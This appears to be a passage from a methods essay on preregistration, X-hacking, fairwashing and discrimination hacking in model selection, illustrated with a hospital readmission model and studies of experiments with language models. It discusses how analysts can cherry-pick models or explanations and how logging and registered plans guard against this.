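*Preregistration* means writing down the analysis and the rule of choice before seeing the results, usually in a public registry that dates the plan. Hofman and colleagues adapt it to predictive models in two phases. Before training, researchers state what they want to predict and from which inputs, how they will divide the data, which metric and threshold they will use, and which simpler models they will compare theirs with. They may already have checked the data for gaps and errors, but must not have examined how the inputs relate to the outcome. After training, but before using the test data, they record the final model and its settings, whether they have ever seen the test data, and any changes since the first phase.

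Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use this form to predict depression among teenagers from survey answers. Several found it hard to commit, and one wanted to register two versions of the problem. Another came to think that missing values should be filled with the most common value, but used the mean because that was the registered plan. At the end, the researchers asked what the students would do if the test result were disappointing. Half described going back to the test data in ways that could make the final score misleading unless they reported every step, even though they had just spent about an hour with a protocol designed to prevent this. Six students are too few to show how common this is.

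Before the sessions, the students had received a version of the data with the outcomes shuffled, so that one teenager's habits were paired with another's mood. They could study each variable without learning what predicted depression. This is a form of *blind analysis*, in which people finalize their choices before they see the real answer. It suits details that nobody can foresee well enough to put in a plan. The hospital's analysts could train some throwaway models on shuffled outcomes and show the committee their feature lists. The lists would be meaningless, but the committee could use them to decide how long a list should be and which questions the rating form should include, before a real list could influence those decisions.

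Blinding is easy to spoil. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) tried to record each study's results without knowing whether it was preregistered, but in most cases they could tell from the paper. The hospital's doctors might likewise recognise a colleague's model from its inputs.

### How well preregistration has worked

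The largest measured difference involves Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The format reduces two kinds of selection at once, because researchers have less room to adjust the analysis and journals can't reject a study for a dull result.

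Ordinary preregistration lacks the journal's promise, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (2024) found that preregistered psychology studies typically had larger samples, but found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents *p-hacking* (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result). Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, call the evidence mixed and point out that the studies with favourable findings grouped preregistrations with Registered Reports.

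Brodeur and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of detail in a preregistration matters. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 economics papers on randomized trials. For 83 of those papers, the trial was registered before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included a detailed analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues then estimated how many times more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one.

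| Papers | Advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered | 1.65 times |
| – without a detailed plan | 2.09 times |
| – with a detailed plan | 1.38 times |

Among preregistered papers with results close to the 5% threshold, the share that just passed was also about 10 percentage points lower when there was a detailed plan. But there was no such difference at the 10% threshold, and papers with detailed plans did not do significantly better on this measure than papers with no preregistration. Brodeur and colleagues say they had not planned this part of their analysis in advance.

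All these comparisons are observational. The economists assigned treatments at random, but nobody randomly assigned research teams to work with or without a plan. Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, and psychologists may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt. Brodeur and colleagues add that the link between plans and credible results might not last if journals made plans compulsory.

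Audits show that researchers often depart from their plans without telling readers, which may help explain the weak record. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked early preregistered studies in psychology. According to Willroth and Atherton (2024), 93% of the 27 studies departed from their plans, and 89% of those did not report every departure. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the papers that followed. Researchers left out a planned hypothesis in 52% of the studies, added one in 57%, and changed a predicted direction in 18%. In another analysis, described in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of 92 published studies kept fully to their registrations.

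Some plans are also too vague to follow. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), an audit of 300 studies, found that plans often lacked methodological details. Claesen and colleagues don't regard every departure from a plan as a fault, since keeping to it can be impractical or unwise. But readers who don't know about a departure will give the result more credit than it deserves.

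### Experiments with AI agents

Venues for AI research do not require preregistration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that they should. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for preregistering studies in which researchers put language models through games, dilemmas and surveys as if they were human participants. Like the hospital's analysts, these researchers can produce many candidates with little effort and show only one.

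To illustrate the problem, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates toward a number one has just seen. She tried 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and other details. The effect was stronger than people usually show in some combinations, absent in others, and reversed in others. A researcher could pick three models from different companies because they all showed anchoring, and reporting their agreement would look like a check on the result.

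Researchers using Vaccaro's template give the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, their rule for handling refusals, and the number of prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they want to test several models, they must list them all in advance and report on every one.

Horton and colleagues argue that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions until one works. She is right about the danger, but researchers can also try those versions before they register. Registration therefore protects best when the decisive evidence is hard to get beforehand. The hospital, for example, can train models cheaply, but it has to wait for evidence from future patients.

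Other critics say that people can game the system by searching widely and registering only the version that worked. To address this, Vaccaro's template includes a question about the history of pilot tests and a signed statement that data collection has not begun. This is the weakest of her answers, because someone willing to conceal a search can leave it off the form, and she accepts that the statement does not guarantee compliance. The question about pilots should still prompt honest researchers to report early attempts they would not have thought worth mentioning. Honest researchers are the majority if Gelman and Loken are right that scientists generally don't cheat.

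A third complaint is that preregistration favours null-hypothesis testing (testing whether the claim of no effect can be rejected) over estimation and prediction. Vaccaro answers that researchers can register an error measure, a decision threshold or a way of splitting the data as easily as a hypothesis test. Hofman and colleagues' form does this for prediction, so the complaint is weak.

The worry that registration stifles discovery is more serious. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and that a surprise becomes more credible when it survives a registered follow-up. This works for someone writing a paper, but a hospital has to decide whether to use a model, and labeling a result as exploratory doesn't settle that. Its committee needs to be free to change its mind, if it then tests the new choice on fresh patients.

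### Proving that nobody looked first

A date stamp proves that a plan existed by a certain time, but not that it was written before its authors saw the results. Brodeur and colleagues posted a plan for their study of preregistration before analysing the data, but they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory because they can't prove that order of events.

Some recent AI papers offer partial proof that their plans were fixed in advance. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) prints a hash of its plan, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use it to check that a copy of the plan is genuine, but the only record of the date is in a private repository. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) comes with its plan, dated amendments and analysis code, and lists every registered prediction, including those that failed. For *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the researchers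 wrote a program that opened certain test sets only if the plan was on file and unaltered. These measures protect well against carelessness, but less well against a researcher who controls both the data and the program and could look at the data some other way.

The hospital could improve on this by having its records office hold the outcomes and log every request for them. But the proof is strongest if the researchers registered the plan before the evidence existed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to studies that use a language model to classify data. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, registers it along with the kinds of model that will qualify, and runs the final analysis with the first qualifying model released afterwards.

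They tried the protocol on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which is presumably none. The other was how often people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. They put both questions to 20 models, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. A combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. They also registered their own plan on 25 March 2026. Of the seven false effects found on the model before that date, six disappeared on the first qualifying model, released six days later.

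These figures may reflect luck more than clever prompting. In the diet task, a false effect meant that the model chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. Coin tosses would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, which is close to the 27% of false effects that carried over to the next model. The protocol is still useful, because many of the results that selection picks out are lucky. But the experiment gives little reason to think that a new model would expose a bias that all the models share.

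Waiting for a new model would not be enough without a registered plan. Four of the six models released after the registration date still produced a false effect with at least one combination, which a researcher free to search could have found. A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. Two registries make this harder, AsPredicted by blocking near-duplicates and OSF by making plans public after a delay. The wait for a new model is short, with a median of about ten days in the period studied.

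The hospital can get the same assurance by running the final test only on patients discharged after the plan is registered. Even if the analysts had already trained a similar model on old records, which nobody can rule out, they could not have known the result of this test when they wrote the plan.

### A one-page plan

Suppose the committee writes its plan before the analysts train the ten models. About 15% of patients return within 30 days, and nurses can call one discharged patient in five. A model with an AUC of 0.67 would put roughly 37% of the returning patients on the call list, compared with 20% for a random list. The other figures below are invented to fit these conditions.

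| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Registration | Deposit this plan in a public registry before training starts. Attach a list of all earlier models and feature lists that the analysts or judges have seen. |
| Objective | Find patients who will return within 30 days. Measure the share of them who are in the fifth of patients with the highest risk scores. |
| Minimum levels | A share of at least 33% on the validation patients, with a gap of no more than 10 points between patients under and over 65. |
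| Candidates | Ten models. The analysts report any they abandon and add no others. |
| Barred inputs | Record numbers, and any field that will change its meaning with the new software. |
| Explanations | The top five features by SHAP, with missing features filled in from the whole patient population. No other version. |
| Judges | Two doctors, a nurse, a pharmacist and a manager. They write down their views separately before they meet. |
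| Hidden from the judges | Each model's type, number, maker and scores. |
| Cases shown | Twenty patients whom the records office draws at random, the same for every model. |
| Choice | The judges may reject a model only for a written reason that they apply to all ten. Of the rest that meet the minimum levels, take the one with the highest share. |
| Tie-break | Treat models within two points of the highest as tied, and draw lots. |
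| Final test | Run the chosen model once on the next 3,000 discharges, while nurses go on choosing whom to call as they do now. Adopt it if the share is at least 30%. Publish the result either way. |
| If no model passes | Keep the present practice. |
| Deviations | Record the date, the change, the reason, what the judges had seen by then, and which model the original rule would have chosen. |

The committee loses very little by drawing lots among models this similar, as the matched pool in the previous section showed, though the method may look careless. A model chosen by lot also has no reputation as the committee's favourite, so people may watch it more closely.

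The judges can still reject a model based on knowledge that the metrics don't capture. This is also the plan's weak point, because a determined judge could find reasons to reject every model but one. Hiding the scores and applying each reason to all ten models makes this harder. If the judges value simplicity for its own sake, they should add it to the objectives and say how much accuracy they would give up for it.

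Willroth and Atherton have reported deviations in lists, tables and footnotes in their own papers. The form matters less than the last entry in the hospital's record. Readers can mostly ignore the deviation if the original rule would have chosen the same model, but otherwise the deviation determined which model was chosen.

### When a fixed rule is a mistake

The plan depends on the committee knowing what it wants, and people often find that out only when they see the options. Suppose the judges look at the twenty cases and notice that several patients came back for planned chemotherapy. No phone call could have prevented those returns, and nobody had thought to exclude them. The committee should then change its rule, because keeping it would mean choosing a model that is good at the wrong task.

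Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time, and that preregistration would mean little for election data they already know well. Gelman discusses the open-ended nature of exploration again in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024).

When a committee changes its rule after seeing the candidates, it is hard to tell whether it has discovered a new objective or just likes one candidate. "Planned returns should not count" suggests a new objective, because it mentions no particular model, applies to all ten, and would make sense to a doctor who had never seen the lists, whereas "Model 3 seems more clinical" meets none of these tests. But a committee that already prefers Model 3 may sincerely arrive at a general principle that happens to favour it, so a good reason is not enough to show that the change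 was harmless.

Where new data are easy to get, Gelman and Loken recommend exploring first and then running a second study under a registered plan. They describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this after finding a large, statistically significant link between political attitudes and visual perception. Before publishing, the three repeated the study with a new sample that they estimated gave them a better than 99% chance of finding the effect again. The effect did not reappear. The p-value was 0.59, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed more than half the time.

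A committee can write some changes into the plan in advance. Vaccaro's template allows staged designs, in which researchers state what they will do if a pilot gives a certain result. The hospital could decide beforehand that if more than a tenth of returns were planned, the analysts will remove them and train all ten models again. If the committee expects to learn a lot from looking at the models, it can first explore last year's without a rule, and then write the plan for this year's.

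## Assembling the set of candidate models

The hospital's plan calls for the analysts to train ten models but doesn't specify how to arrive at those ten. Software can train many models in an afternoon, so the analysts have a lot of influence over which feature lists the committee sees. If all ten lists happen to put medications near the top, the committee won't learn that other models predict readmission just as well without them.

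### Searching for a preferred explanation

An analyst can get the explanation she wants without falsifying anything, by training many models, keeping the accurate ones, and reporting one whose explanation supports her conclusion. Each choice she makes along the way, such as the type of model or how to fill in missing values, may be one any reviewer would accept. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, named this practice by analogy with p-hacking and measured how often it could succeed.

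Suppose a baseline model has accuracy b. Let R be the set of trained models with accuracy of at least b, and let C be the set of models that support the conclusion the analyst wants, for example by ranking a certain feature below third place. The analyst can report any model in both R and C.

She can find one by *cherry-picking*, running an ordinary search for accurate models and then looking through the results. If a share q of the models in R also belong to C, and she trains n models from R independently, her chance of getting at least one that suits her is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When one accurate model in ten supports her conclusion, her chance is 65% with ten models and 96% with thirty.

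She can also use *directed search*, in which the software searches for models that are accurate and also give the desired explanation. To make a feature look unimportant, it maximises accuracy while minimising the average size of the feature's SHAP values. This produces a Pareto front of models, and she picks the one that best suits her story and still beats the baseline. Sharma and colleagues note that she could add other objectives, such as a low risk of getting caught.

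The researchers tested cherry-picking on 23 public datasets, each a table with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. The baseline was a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) with default settings. They then spent one hour per dataset running auto-sklearn, a program that tries combinations of data preparation, model type and settings. The search optimized only for accuracy. Afterwards, they checked whether the baseline's most important feature had dropped out of the top three.

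In about a third of the datasets, no model that beat the baseline pushed the baseline's leading feature out of the top three. In a similar share, nearly every model that beat the baseline did. An analyst has the most freedom when some accurate models support her conclusion and others contradict it, so this second group isn't necessarily the easiest to abuse. The default random forest was the exception in those datasets, and an analyst who wanted to keep its leading feature would have had trouble.

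An analyst can also choose a model that reverses the direction of an effect. In a dataset on cardiac disease, the three leading features were about as important in the new models as in the baseline, so they would be hard to hide. But several models that beat the baseline reversed the effect of height. An analyst could use one of them to argue that being tall protects against heart disease, without mentioning that the baseline and other models showed the opposite or no effect.

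For directed search, the researchers targeted the four leading features in each dataset, 92 in all, and ran each search for 12 hours. They compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to select what to try next. Bayesian search did better for most features, matching random search's best result three hours earlier on average, while random search was ahead by about 55 minutes for the rest. Sharma and colleagues reported an average threefold speed-up.

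Neither method found a defensible model for 20 of the 92 features, which the researchers take as a sign that these features resist X-hacking. But they define a defensible model by its accuracy, so some of the 20 may look resistant only because the baseline was hard to beat.

In 15 of the 23 datasets, directed search took less than an hour to find a model that beat the baseline and moved the baseline's leading feature out of the top three. The median time for those 15 was 47 seconds. The researchers offer no evidence that anyone has used such a search in published work, but it would be hard to detect because the finished paper would look like any other.

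### Why overlapping features leave room

An analyst can shift importance away from a feature at little cost if another feature carries the same information. Suppose a patient's risk is y = x₁ + error, where x₁ is prior admissions in standard units and the error has variance 1. The hospital also records days spent in hospital last year, x₂ = x₁ + n, where n is independent noise with standard deviation s. A model that moves a share w of the weight from x₁ to x₂ predicts

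(1 − w)x₁ + wx₂ = x₁ + wn,

so its mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + w²s². If the analysts accept any model whose error is within 2% of the best, w can be as large as √0.02 / s.

| Noise, s | Correlation of the two features | Lowest weight on prior admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

When SHAP fills in missing features from the whole patient population, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model like this one is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average, so changing the weight changes the feature's importance. If the two features are almost identical, the analyst can even give prior admissions a negative weight, which makes them appear to lower the risk.

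Sharma and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated data. Importance shifted easily between two nearly identical features, and less easily as added noise made them differ. They conclude that if all the features were independent, nobody could manipulate SHAP values without changing the model's accuracy, but features in hospital records are rarely independent.

### How much room AutoML packages leave

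Auto-sklearn is one of several packages for automated machine learning, or AutoML. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two others, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each package they took the models within a set margin of the best and computed

XHack = 1 − (the largest share of these models that have any one feature in their top k).

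For example, if seven of the hospital's ten models have medications among their top five features, and no other feature is in the top five of more than seven models, XHack is 0.3.

At small margins, AutoGluon scored close to zero on most datasets. H2O produced fewer models, but its scores were clearly higher and varied more across datasets. AutoGluon's many models made similar predictions. A larger pool therefore doesn't always give an analyst more explanations to choose from, and a team's choice of software can matter more than the number of models it trains.

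Some of the gap may come from the researchers measuring feature importance in two ways, rather than from disagreement between models. For most models they scrambled each feature and recorded the loss of performance, but for H2O's neural networks they used the weights inside the network. Neural networks made up 12.4% of H2O's near-best models at a 1% margin and 29.9% at a 15% margin. The researchers also limited H2O to 20 models because it kept running out of memory. This probably doesn't explain H2O's higher scores, since small sets tend to score low and a set with one model always scores zero.

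A score of zero means only that every model has one particular feature in its top k. An analyst could still choose which other features appear beside it, so Woźnica and colleagues overstate the result when they write that a score of zero leaves no room for manipulation.

### Making a model look fair

People also use explanations to judge whether a model treats groups equally, which gives a company a reason to search for an explanation that makes its model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) examines this for *surrogates*, simple models that imitate a complicated one in a form people can follow. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the original. Its unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Fairwashing means presenting a surrogate that has high fidelity but is much less unfair than the original.

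A surrogate with high fidelity can still hide a gap in how a model treats two groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 35% of women, and women make up a fifth of the applicants. The lender finds a surrogate that copies the model exactly for men but approves an additional 25% of all the women. The surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of applicants, yet it approves men and women at the same rate.

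*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) measures this risk by the range of unfairness among surrogates with similar fidelity to the original model. If they are all about as unfair as the original, a lender cannot choose one that makes its model look much fairer.

An auditor could catch this lender by checking fidelity for each group, because it is 100% for men and 75% for women. But a surrogate with 95% fidelity in both groups could lower the approval rate for men by 5 points and raise it for women by 5, shrinking the apparent gap from 25 points to 15. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which is mainly about explanations of what would have changed a decision, notes that auditors cannot completely eliminate fairwashing. Any imperfect surrogate will fit some groups better than others, so a small difference in fidelity is weak evidence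 of fairwashing.

A lender can also choose the model itself to mislead the explanation method. SHAP tests a model on artificial inputs that may combine one person's values with another's. Two models can make identical predictions for real applicants but different predictions for these artificial ones. The lender can therefore pick a model that discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs, and the explanation will omit the protected characteristic.

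*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called AXE that uses only real cases. AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar to the person being assessed on those features, and tests whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for that person. It caught this kind of fairwashing every time in the paper's tests. But it cannot prove that a model uses the listed features, because a near-copy of a feature would predict the output about as well.

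### Discrimination hacking

A team that sincerely wants a fair model can mislead itself even without relying on explanations of the models. If it tests many models on one sample and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups, that gap may be small partly by luck. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination hacking, whether or not the team intends it.

One study trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. It did this ten times, each time with a different split of the data into training and test cases. The table compares the average gap across the ten splits with the gap on the split that most favoured logistic regression.

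| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was on average about twice as unfair as the other models, but a team that looked only at this division would have picked it as the fairest. On a German credit dataset, its gap averaged 9.2% but fell to 0.8% on its best division. This second example is weaker because the other models' averages were nearly as high.

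Averaging over many divisions of the data reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't show how the models would perform in a different population. When Black and colleagues trained and tested the models in the county that contains Boston, the random forest had the smallest gap, at 1.0%. In a more rural area nearby, its gap was 5.9%, while the support vector machine's was only 2.7%. Logistic regression's gap was 8.7% in the first county and 30.6% in the rural area. More test cases from the first county wouldn't have revealed these changes.

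Searching for a fairer model can still work. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) sampled up to 100 models from a pool of 10,000, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On a dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the chosen decision tree's gap was 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's. For the other types of model, the improvement was between 0.6 and 1.7 points. Random forests also became slightly more accurate, while logistic regression became less accurate.

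On the German credit data, the same procedure brought no significant improvement. The dataset is much smaller, and the models had little unfairness to remove. The chosen model was the fairest of the 100 at most 1.75% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. On the income data, it was the fairest 73% of the time for decision trees and 30% to 37% for random forests.

Chance can also affect the model that researchers start with. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Cooper and colleagues, who averaged models over many resampled versions of datasets known for producing biased models and found that the averaged models were already fair. Some of the fairness improvements that other researchers reported may therefore have come from starting with an unusually unfair model.

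### The case for letting experts choose

Rudin and colleagues see a large pool of good models mainly as an opportunity. Normally, when an expert spots a flaw in a model, the analysts have to turn the complaint into a new objective, retrain, and show the expert the result, which may have a different flaw. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. If the analysts instead start by finding all the good models of a simple type, the expert can look through them and pick one without the flaw.

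TreeFARMS finds every small decision tree that performs nearly as well as the best, and TimberTrek displays the trees so that people can explore them. One display covers the 1,365 best trees for a dataset on criminal reoffending. Analysts can also check every tree against a rule, such as one requiring that predicted risk never fall as prior admissions rise, to learn whether a good tree satisfies the rule and how much less accurate it is than the best tree.

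Simple models can be nearly as accurate as complicated ones. Rudin and colleagues compared seven types of model on loan records, and a single decision tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate, close to boosted trees and a neural network. They argue that this is common when outcomes are noisy, as with loan defaults and hospital readmissions. Noise makes complicated models overfit, so simple ones do about as well, and a larger fraction of simple models are close to the best.

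Finding these sets used to take a lot of time and memory. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) presents a program that finds almost all of the good decision trees using orders of magnitude less time and memory. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) extends the approach to models that classify images.

There is also a legal argument for searching. Under American discrimination law, a company can be liable for turning down an equally effective practice that would do less harm to a protected group. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) observes that equally accurate models are common and that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find one that discriminates less than its first attempt. On this view, a company that trains only one model needs to justify not looking for others.

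Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, propose using disagreement among good models as information. In their example, several models predict deaths from Covid-19, and a curve for each model shows how the predicted risk changes with age. Comparing the curves shows whether the data have one clear description or several conflicting ones. An overseer who sees all the curves is less likely to mistake one model's account for a fact about the disease.

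These writers and Sharma and colleagues could be describing the same pool. Rudin and colleagues are right about the hospital if the committee wants a model for prediction, the doctors' objections reflect real flaws more often than unfamiliar truths, and the model they prefer predicts as well for future patients as the ones they reject. Barring a record number probably meets these conditions. Rejecting a model because it makes little use of medications may not, since the doctors could be wrong about medications. Rudin and colleagues' paper is a perspective piece and doesn't compare experts' choices with random ones.

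The worry about X-hacking is justified if the person choosing the model has a conclusion to defend, the features overlap, and readers take the chosen model's explanation as evidence about the world without seeing the other models. Using simple models doesn't remove this worry. A small tree shows exactly how it reaches its output, but an X-hacked explanation can be perfectly faithful too. For example, the chosen model may really not use prior admissions. The explanation misleads readers by suggesting that the data require such a model.

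So if the committee chooses a model partly for its feature list, it shouldn't then publish that list as evidence of what drives readmission.

### Generating and logging the pool

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for deciding how many models to train. Before starting, the developer states what it costs to train another model and how much an improvement is worth. After each model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from training one more, and stops when a gain of that size would be worth less than the cost.

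The limit multiplies two quantities: the chance that the next model beats the best so far, and the most it could improve on it. With 95% confidence, the chance after t models is at most

1 − ((t − 1) / 0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

which is 44% after 10 models, 11% after 60 and 7% after 100. If the fairest model so far has a gap of 5 points, another model can remove at most those 5 points. After 60 models, the expected gain from one more is therefore at most about 0.6 points.

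Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this limit stays valid even if the developer checks it after every model. It is also very conservative. Among independent models, the 61st has on average a 1.6% chance of being the best so far. In tests on lending, employment and mortgage data, Hays and colleagues found that the real gain per model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was extremely small after fewer than ten. A developer can show the calculation to a court or an auditor as evidence of a reasonable search.

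The rule makes sense only for an objective worth pursuing, because adding models to a matched pool mostly makes the selected model more appealing. The hospital has little reason to go beyond ten models unless it has a measurable goal, such as narrowing the gap between younger and older patients.

The search program should not use any score based on explanations. If the analysts tell it to favour sensible-looking feature lists, they are running a directed search, even if they only want to save the committee time. The committee would then see ten sensible lists and might conclude that the data clearly support them. The analysts can still build in rules that the committee wrote beforehand, such as a ban on record numbers, because these rules restrict what the model may do and can be checked without an explanation.

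Keeping explanation scores out of the model search prevents analysts from steering it toward a preferred explanation, but they can still cherry-pick from the models it produces. In the experiment on 23 datasets, Auto-sklearn optimized only for accuracy, yet for about two-thirds of the datasets it produced a model in which the leading feature no longer ranked first. The analysts should therefore finalize the set of candidate models before anyone computes an explanation.

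It also matters who draws up the shortlist. Suppose the analysts train 60 models that meet the minimum levels, and 12 of them rank medications first. An analyst who likes that result could give the committee ten lists that all have medications at the top. If the records office draws ten models at random instead, about two of them will rank medications first, the same share as in the full pool. The person who runs the search should also have no stake in the result. Using two AutoML packages would make the pool depend less on either one.

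Black and colleagues recommend that developers record the analyses they ran before settling on a model and report exploratory work separately from the final figures. The hospital's log might look like this.

| What the analysts record | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The package, its version, and the model types and settings it may try, before training | Narrowing the search until it gives the desired result |
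| Random seeds and how they divided the data | Retraining until a lucky division turns up |
| Every model they train, with its scores, including failures | Quietly dropping inconvenient models |
| The stopping rule and when it took effect | Stopping once a favourite is ahead |
| Who first computed an explanation, when, and by which methods | Choosing the pool by its explanations |
| How they drew the shortlist | Picking the ten by hand |

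Sharma and colleagues think a preregistered plan could help, provided it covers the whole range of models and settings that the software may search. An analyst could still search privately before registering the plan, as with any preregistration. To check for this, an outsider with access to the data could run a new search and plot how important the feature is across all the accurate models. If the reported model is far out in the tail of this distribution, there is reason to question it, although the outsider's search may not be typical of what a reasonable analyst would try.

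Readers of the log should expect some rejected models to turn out later to be better than the chosen one. Laufer and colleagues found that this happens regularly in honest searches, and more often as the number of candidates grows. They advise against punishing companies for passing over such models. A company that expected punishment would have good reason to train fewer models or keep no log.

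## Guiding an overseer through the trade-offs between models

The committee still has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another, however carefully the analysts assemble the pool. Suppose the hospital now wants the nurses' call list to include as many returning patients as possible, to include returning patients under and over 65 at equal rates, and to depend on few inputs, because staff check each input by hand. Suppose also that six models form the Pareto front.

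| Model | Returning patients caught | Gap between age groups | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 38% | 9 points | 40 |
| G | 37% | 6 points | 30 |
| H | 36% | 7 points | 12 |
| J | 35% | 3 points | 25 |
| K | 34% | 5 points | 8 |
| L | 33% | 2 points | 35 |

### Before, after or during the search

The committee can state its preferences before the search, as in the one-page plan, by fixing weights or minimum levels. Software then finds the best model, and anyone can check afterwards that it followed the rule. But weights are hard to set because their effect depends on the scale of each objective, as *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) points out. Here the number of inputs varies by 32 across the front, while the share of patients caught varies by only 5 percentage points, so with equal weights on the raw numbers the choice would depend almost entirely on the number of inputs.

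The committee can instead wait until the software has found the whole front, and then look through it. This is easy with six models, but with hundreds, even a plot designed for many objectives becomes cluttered, as Osika and colleagues show for a reservoir problem with four objectives. Highlighting the best model for each objective makes the plot easier to read, but those extreme models may not suit anyone.

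In the third approach, the committee states its preferences during the search. The system shows one or a few models, then uses the committee's reaction to find the next ones. *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) describes two phases in such sessions. People first learn what is achievable, then refine their choice within the region they like.

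### One round of four methods

In a *reference-point method*, the committee names the levels it wants, such as 37% caught, a gap of 4 points and 15 inputs. No model achieves all three. The system expresses each model's shortfall on each objective as a fraction of the range across the front, and returns the model whose worst shortfall is smallest. Model J's worst shortfall is 40%, because it misses the target for patients caught by 2 points out of a range of 5. Model H's worst shortfall is 43%, for the gap, so the system returns J. The committee then accepts J or changes its targets. The version that Afsar and colleagues tested also shifts the targets slightly to find alternatives, and returns one more model than there are objectives.

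*NIMBUS* starts from a current model, here J, and the committee puts each objective into one of five classes: improve it, improve it up to a stated level, keep it as it is, let it worsen to a stated limit, or let it change freely. The committee must ask for an improvement in at least one objective and allow at least one other to worsen. Suppose it wants fewer inputs, is content with the 35% that J catches, and will accept a gap of up to 7 points. Only H fits, so the system returns it. On a larger front, the system can return up to four models per round.

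*NAUTILUS* starts from an imaginary model with the worst value on the front for every objective: 33% caught, a gap of 9 points and 40 inputs. E-NAUTILUS is a version that lets people pick from several points at each step. A committee using it with two planned steps might see two points, each halfway between the imaginary model and a real one.

- Towards H: 34.5% caught, a gap of 8 points and 26 inputs.
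- Towards J: 34% caught, a gap of 6 points and 32.5 inputs.

For each halfway point, some real model is at least as good in every respect, though the point itself is not a model anyone could install. Both points improve on the start in every respect, so the committee never has to accept a loss. Either choice still rules out some models. Picking the first point leaves only H and J within reach, and picking the second leaves only G, J and K.

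The *Zionts–Wallenius method* assumes that the committee's preferences amount to a weighted sum of the objectives. The system might begin by rescaling each objective from 0 to 1 and weighting all three equally, which puts K narrowly ahead of H. The analyst then asks whether the committee would accept a gap 2 points wider and 4 more inputs to catch 2 points more of the returning patients. If the committee says yes, the system discards all weights that favour K over H and tries others. Doubling the weight on patients caught puts H first, and the analyst can then ask the committee to compare H with G.

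A weighted sum cannot select some models on a front, whatever the weights. For example, a compromise that falls slightly short of the average of two extremes always loses to one of them. People sometimes choose such options. *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making* (Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius, 1990) reports an experiment in which 72 management students chose a washing machine from a list. No weighted sum could have selected 12 of the 22 undominated machines, but 42 of the students chose one of those 12. When the same students chose a home, only 4 chose an option that no weighted sum could have selected.

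### How the procedure shapes the choice

The students used a *free search*. They named target levels, the program displayed the options in that direction, and they moved a cursor to the one they liked best. They could then go anywhere, including back.

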